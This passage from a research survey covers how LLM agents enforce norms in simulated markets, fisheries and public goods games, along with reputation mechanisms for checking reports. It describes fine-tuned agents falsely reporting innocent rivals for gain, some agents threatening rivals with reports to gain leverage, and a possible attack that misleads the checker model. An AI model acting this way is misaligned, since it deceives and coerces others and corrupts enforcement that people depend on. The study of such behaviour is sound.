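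In the fishery it scored 3.14, because the same kind of fine-tuned agent reported mostly accurately there. Ye and Steinhardt attribute this accuracy to the agents' self-interest. In the fishery, a rival that overfishes does more damage than one that holds back, whereas a marketing agent benefits from removing any rival, honest or not, since all rivals compete for the same votes.

Reporting a heavy fisher saves far more fish than reporting a restrained one. The lake holds at most 3,000 fish, and the population grows fastest, by 225 fish a round, when it is at half that number. Twenty agents could therefore take about 11 fish each in every round without depleting the lake. An agent that takes the maximum of 100 uses up the shares of almost nine agents. If all twenty took 100, the fishery would collapse in the second round of fishing.

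Accurate reports may also have been easier to make in the fishery, where agents could see what the others had caught. A marketing agent saw only the most popular posts of the previous round. The difference probably isn't due to violators being more common in the fishery, which would have made even careless reports accurate more often. In samples of transcripts that Ye and Steinhardt used to check their measurements, the violation judge flagged 55% of agents in the fishery and 56% in the chatbot setting.

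In marketing and chatbots, hostile agents instructed only to win made somewhat more false reports than compliant agents did. Hostile agents approached the level of the fine-tuned agents only when their instructions hinted at abusing the system. In the fishery, even the agents told only to win filed so many false reports that most agents had been removed within three rounds. The mechanism scored 0.81 there, worse than removing agents at random.

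### Instructions or profit?

The fine-tuned agents reported innocent rivals without being told to. Profit partly explains this, since each agent gets more votes when it has fewer rivals. If 16 marketing agents share 64 votes equally, each gets 4. Once half of them are gone, each remaining agent gets 8.

But the agents don't seem to have calculated how much they would gain. If votes are split equally, removing one rival raises an agent's share by about 7% with 16 agents and by less than 2% with 64, yet the rate of false reports hardly changed with the number of agents. Ye and Steinhardt suggest that false reports may be worthwhile whenever the mechanism allows them, since agents lose nothing by making them, or that the models may be too unsophisticated to adjust their strategy to the competition.

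The amount of fine-tuning affected how often agents filed reports. In the marketing setting, agents trained on 1,000 examples filed none. Between 10,000 and 20,000 examples, false reports by non-compliant agents increased, and so did accurate reports by compliant ones. Since the rewards were the same in each case, the difference must have come from training. When Ye and Steinhardt repeated the experiment with another model, GPT-OSS-120B, they also found that most reports in the marketing and chatbot settings were false.

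The compliant agents' accurate reports are harder to interpret. An accurate report removes a competitor just as a false one does, so these agents may have been following instructions, pursuing votes, or both. Their low number of false reports is more informative, because self-interest cannot explain why they filed so few when false reports would also have benefited them.

A few fine-tuned agents used the duty to report as a threat. Some in the fishery threatened to report competitors to gain leverage over them, and some in the marketing setting asked other agents to report a third agent. Ye and Steinhardt describe such messages as rare. Penalising false reports would not necessarily stop such threats, because an agent can also demand a favour for withholding an accurate report.

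### Scoring the reporters

Ye and Steinhardt then tried four mechanisms that check reports before removing an agent. A small language model reads the reporter's reason and what the accused agent did in its last three rounds, then decides whether the agent violated a norm. In the terms used for the translation market, the agents supply complaints and the model is the platform's internal enforcer, which verifies them.

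The simplest version, called Checked, runs this check on every report and removes the accused if the checker finds a clear violation. Liars can keep making false reports because there is no penalty for a rejected one. A second version, Backfire, removes the reporter if the checker rejects the report. This deters liars, but it also removes honest agents that make a mistake or whose accurate report the checker wrongly rejects.

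The other two mechanisms keep a reliability score for each reporter:

```
                      2 + accurate reports
reliability  =  ---------------------------------------
                3 + accurate reports + penalty points
```

Every agent starts with a reliability score of 2/3. When one agent reports another, the reporter's score is added to a running total for the accused. A check happens only once that total reaches 2/3, after which the total returns to zero and the scores of all the reporters go up or down. A new agent can therefore trigger a check alone, while one that has lied needs further reports to support its accusation.

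In RepVote, each false report adds one penalty point. In EscRepVote, the first adds three points, the second six and the third nine. For an agent with no accurate reports, the scores fall as follows:

| False reports | Reliability in RepVote | Reliability in EscRepVote | Accurate reports needed to return to 2/3 (RepVote) | Accurate reports needed to return to 2/3 (EscRepVote) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
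| 1 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 2 | 6 |
| 2 | 0.40 | 0.17 | 4 | 18 |
| 3 | 0.33 | 0.10 | 6 | 36 |

The escalation is meant to stop agents from building trust with accurate reports and then exploiting it with false ones. Under RepVote, an agent that files 100 reports can include 33 false ones without falling below its starting score, provided it files the accurate ones first. Under EscRepVote, it can include only five. Ye and Steinhardt prove that if a fixed share of an agent's reports is false, however small, its reliability under EscRepVote eventually falls towards zero.

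That proof covers a single agent whose reports the checker always judges correctly, and it describes the long run. In the simulations, the checker made mistakes and agents reacted to each other for only 15 rounds. The scores below compare fine-tuned agents with agents told outright to abuse reports:

| Mechanism | Marketing, fine-tuned | Chatbots, fine-tuned | Fishery, fine-tuned | Marketing, told to abuse | Chatbots, told to abuse | Fishery, told to abuse |
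| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Remove anyone reported | 1.33 | 1.10 | 3.14 | 0.91 | 0.74 | 0.92 |
| Checked | 1.89 | 1.89 | 3.76 | 1.34 | 1.36 | 0.92 |
| Backfire | 1.95 | 0.72 | 4.23 | **3.00** | **6.83** | **2.45** |
| RepVote | 2.30 | 1.41 | **7.65** | 1.63 | 1.62 | 1.56 |
| EscRepVote | **2.76** | **2.39** | 4.47 | 1.94 | 1.83 | 2.23 |

Backfire works best against agents told to abuse reports, because they lie so often that they soon get themselves removed. It does worse than chance with fine-tuned chatbots, because mistakes by the honest agents and the checker do more harm than the deterrence does good. An honest agent under Backfire has so much to lose from making a false accusation that it would do better never to report anyone. By contrast, the bank that reports every transaction and the inspector that fines everyone had too little to lose from false accusations.

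EscRepVote came first or second in 11 of the 12 combinations of setting and non-compliant agent that Ye and Steinhardt tested. The exception was marketing with agents told only to win, where Checked did best, scoring 3.38 to EscRepVote's 3.25. Checked also did best with chatbots told only to win. Ye and Steinhardt recommend EscRepVote to designers who don't know what kind of agent to expect.

Reliability scores can also reduce the computation used for checks, because reports from known liars trigger fewer of them. EscRepVote used less computation for checks than Checked did in eight of the 12 combinations. It used 37% less with fine-tuned chatbots, but 71% more with marketing agents told to abuse reports.

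Under EscRepVote, false reports reduce an agent's influence but never remove it, so a liar that breaks no other norm can stay in the market. An agent with no interest in reporting loses nothing when its score falls. The simulations also had no newcomers. In an open market, a discredited agent might leave and return under a new name with its score reset to 2/3, unless the designer required a deposit or proof of identity.

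None of these mechanisms makes agents look for violations. Ye and Steinhardt suggest that a future platform could require each agent to review a randomly chosen agent every few rounds to stay on the platform, or it could pay agents small bonuses for accurate reports. The review requirement would be a check norm backed by a sanction. They warn that each option would create new opportunities for abuse.

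### How far the simulations can be trusted

The users in the marketing and chatbot settings were language models playing people. Their votes determined which posts or answers succeeded, and real customers might favor different ones. The finding that agents try to remove rivals depends less on the users' tastes, because rivals compete for votes whatever the users prefer.

A language model also judged which agents were violators, and therefore which reports were false. Ye and Steinhardt compared its verdicts with those of a more capable model, and the two agreed on 81% to 89% of agents. When they disagreed, the judge had usually missed a violation. It caught only 76% to 80% of the violators that the stronger model identified, so some reports counted as false were probably accurate. These errors are unlikely to explain the whole pattern, because non-compliant agents also linked their reports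 to competition in their written reasoning much more often than compliant agents did. The comparison would not detect any mistakes that both models made.

The mixture of agents was artificial too. Half of each population was non-compliant, and a mechanism that relies on honest reporters might work better or worse with other proportions. Ye and Steinhardt note that a sophisticated agent could also attack the checker directly, perhaps with posts worded to mislead it. Their simulations do not cover such attacks.

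### Agents that punish because their instructions say so

In Warnakulasuriya, Dissanayake and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution of Cooperation in LLM-Agent Societies*, the agents had explicit instructions about whom to punish. Eight agents met for meals in two groups of four and split the bill equally. Each could order a cheap meal or a more attractive expensive one, and since the others paid most of the difference, each was tempted to order the expensive meal. Every agent ran on the same model, Llama 3, and its instructions assigned it one of four strategies from an older mathematical model by Boyd and Richerson:

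| Strategy | What it orders | Whom it punishes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reluctant cooperator | The expensive meal until someone punishes it, then the cheap one | Nobody |
| Easy-going cooperator | The cheap meal | Nobody |
| Cooperator-punisher | The cheap meal | Agents that order the expensive meal |
| Moralist | The cheap meal | The same agents, those that fail to punish them, and those that fail to punish non-punishers |

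The moralists follow a metanorm that goes one level further than the one in Axelrod's simulation. After each meal, a formula used the payoffs of an agent and another chosen at random to set the probability that the agent would adopt the other's strategy. The probability was 50% if their payoffs were equal, 88% if the other agent was ahead by 2, and more than 99% if the other was ahead by 5.

Warnakulasuriya and colleagues ran six simulations of ten meals each, one for each combination of starting population and punishment costs:

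| Starting population | Costs left to the model | Punishment costs the target 3 and the punisher 1 | Punishment costs the target 6 and the punisher 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 moralists, 2 reluctant cooperators, 2 cooperator-punishers, 1 easy-going cooperator | Reluctant cooperators take over | Moralists and cooperator-punishers remain | Only moralists remain |
| 2 moralists, 3 reluctant cooperators, 2 cooperator-punishers, 1 easy-going cooperator | Reluctant cooperators dominate | Only moralists remain | Moralists and cooperator-punishers remain |

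In all four runs with stated costs, the punishing strategies drove out the reluctant cooperators. In the two runs without them, the model had to set the severity of punishment itself, and the reluctant cooperators won. Warnakulasuriya and colleagues infer that the model set the penalties too low. A designer who lets the enforcer choose the size of a sanction might have the same problem.

We cannot tell from these runs whether a penalty of 6 works better than one of 3. Moralists took over completely with the higher penalty in one population and with the lower penalty in the other. Once nobody orders the expensive meal, moralists and cooperator-punishers have nobody to punish and earn the same, so agents switch between the two strategies at random. With only one run per condition, chance could have decided which strategy was left. Warnakulasuriya and colleagues call their results preliminary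 and say the results need more systematic testing.

The experiment is better evidence about obedience. The agents always ordered the meal their strategy required, and they very reliably punished the right agents, including those that had failed to punish. But none of them had to decide whether enforcement was worthwhile, because their instructions told them to punish and the formula determined which instructions they would follow next. Warnakulasuriya and colleagues had also spent considerable time adjusting the prompts, because long and complicated ones led to inconsistent answers. A designer can probably get a language model to carry out a clearly stated enforcement obligation in a simple game, even one that concerns other enforcers, but the agents in this experiment had no opportunity to gain by neglecting it.

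### Agents that nobody told to punish

Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, removed the instructions but kept the cost of enforcement. Seven copies of a model played 15 rounds of a public goods game adapted from a 2006 experiment with people. In each round, every agent received 20 tokens and chose how many to put in a common pool. The game multiplied the pool by 1.6 and divided it equally among the members.

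Before contributing, each agent chose between a group that allowed sanctions and one that didn't. Members of the first group had 20 more tokens to keep or spend on sanctions. Each token spent on a reward gave another agent one token, and each token spent on a punishment took three from the agent punished. The prompts included these rules but no goal or norm, so no agent had a duty to contribute or to enforce.

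If all seven agents join the sanctioning group, an agent gains about 15.4 tokens by keeping its 20 tokens instead of contributing them (20 − 20 × 1.6 ÷ 7). The other six could make this unprofitable by spending one token each on punishment, which would take 18 tokens from the free-rider. But each of the six would end up with more tokens if it left the punishing to the others.

The older type of model, which answers without an extended period of reasoning, mostly contributed. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, did so less:

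| Players | Average contribution (out of 20) | Choices of the sanctioning group | Punishments per reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| People in the 2006 experiment | 18.3 | 93% in the final rounds | 1.66 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18.7 | 99.6% | 0.06 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 98% | 0.05 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 98% | 0.00 |
| o3-mini, high reasoning setting | 12.6 | 70% | 0.88 |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 48% | 0.08 |
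| o1-mini | 5.4 | 28% | 0.60 |

The first three models supported cooperation almost entirely with rewards, while people punished more often than they rewarded. If agents rely on the threat of punishment and everyone contributes, nobody has to spend tokens on punishing. To make up for the 15.4 tokens with rewards alone, each agent would have to give about three tokens to each of the other six in every round. These transfers leave the group's total unchanged, but an agent that contributes and gives no rewards keeps the 18 tokens that each of the others gives away. Rewarding works well among copies of one generous model but might not survive in a market with programs that take rewards and give none.

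Punishment could also be wasteful. The groups of o3-mini on its high reasoning setting earned an average of 37 tokens a round, less than the 40 they would have earned if nobody had contributed or sanctioned anyone. Contributions increase a group's total earnings and rewards leave them unchanged, so punishments presumably caused the loss.

A model's own cooperation doesn't predict its readiness to punish others. Li and Shirado (2025), in *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, tested both separately, with 100 trials of each model in each game. In one game, the model had to decide whether to contribute to a group project. In another, it was a bystander that could pay to punish someone who had failed to cooperate with a third player:

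| Model | Contributes to the project | Punishes as a bystander |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 96 | 98 |
| o1 (reasoning) | 20 | 59 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 100 | 100 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking (reasoning) | 2 | 81 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 23 | 95 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | 0 | 100 |

DeepSeek-R1 never contributed and always punished. A designer therefore shouldn't assume that how well a program follows a norm predicts how strictly it will enforce it. The reasoning models cooperated less than their non-reasoning counterparts in all four model families that Li and Shirado tested, but the effect of reasoning on punishment varied. It reduced bystander punishment in OpenAI's and Google's models and increased it in DeepSeek's and Anthropic's.

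The bystander gained nothing by punishing, so neither a duty nor a payment explains these decisions. The models may have learned to punish from their training text, which contains many descriptions of people punishing cheats and probably of these games. GPT-4o's behavior also depended heavily on the situation. It punished 98 times out of 100 as a bystander but hardly at all in the public goods game, where it could give rewards instead and no other copy contributed little enough to count as a free rider.

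The results show that models can differ widely in how they enforce norms when nobody has told them what to do. However, all the models tested date from 2024 or early 2025, and their makers have since replaced them with far more capable ones, so the results are a poor guide to what any current model would do.

### Who should react to a violation?

An agent that decides for itself when to enforce a norm must also judge whether it is the right agent to do so. Rai, Kuang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Right and Wrong*, tested whether models can predict how people make that judgement. They asked 871 people how three groups would and should react to 450 everyday norm violations, such as a person wearing a friend's underwear. The groups were the violator's family and close friends, acquaintances and colleagues, and strangers. At least three people rated each scenario. Six models, among them GPT-5.2,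 Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, answered the same questions.

People expected the reaction to depend heavily on the relationship:

| Observer | Confronts the violator | Does nothing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Family or close friend | 35% | 22% |
| Acquaintance or colleague | 12.5% | 38% |
| Stranger | 8% | 60% |

The models predicted too many sanctions, with more gossip and verbal confrontation than people expected. The smaller open models overestimated gossip among acquaintances by as much as 66%, but the more capable models correctly predicted that strangers often do nothing. When asked what observers *should* do, the models shifted from gossip to open confrontation, while people still favoured restraint.

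The models became less accurate at predicting whether an observer would impose any sanction as social distance increased. Rai and colleagues use a score, with a maximum of 1, that combines the share of predicted sanctions that were correct with the share of expected sanctions that the model predicted. Their paper gives inconsistent averages for close ties, 0.8 in one passage and 0.69 in another, but the average for strangers was lower, at 0.48. The models also rarely predicted that a violator's family might feel ashamed or guilty. For close ties, people mentioned those feelings in about 19% of responses, and the models in 4% to 11%. Such feelings can lead relatives to apologise or put things right, which makes a sanction from anyone else less necessary.

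The scores compare the models with what people expect, which isn't always what happens. Rai and colleagues point out that people tend to overestimate how readily others enforce norms, so the models may be even further from real behaviour than the scores suggest. The scenarios came from American society, and all the raters answered questions about that society.

The benchmark tests predictions about people, and a model that predicts too much punishment may not punish too much itself. A market inspector also wouldn't need a close relationship with the sellers to have the right to intervene, since its enforcement obligation specifies which violations to act on. Excessive punishment is a greater risk with a vague duty, such as the "responsibility" to report in Ye and Steinhardt's simulations, because each agent has to decide which lapses deserve a reaction. If the agents' decisions followed the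 models' predictions, they would report minor lapses that people would let pass. A designer can reduce this risk by specifying who must react to which violation and allowing everyone else to do nothing.
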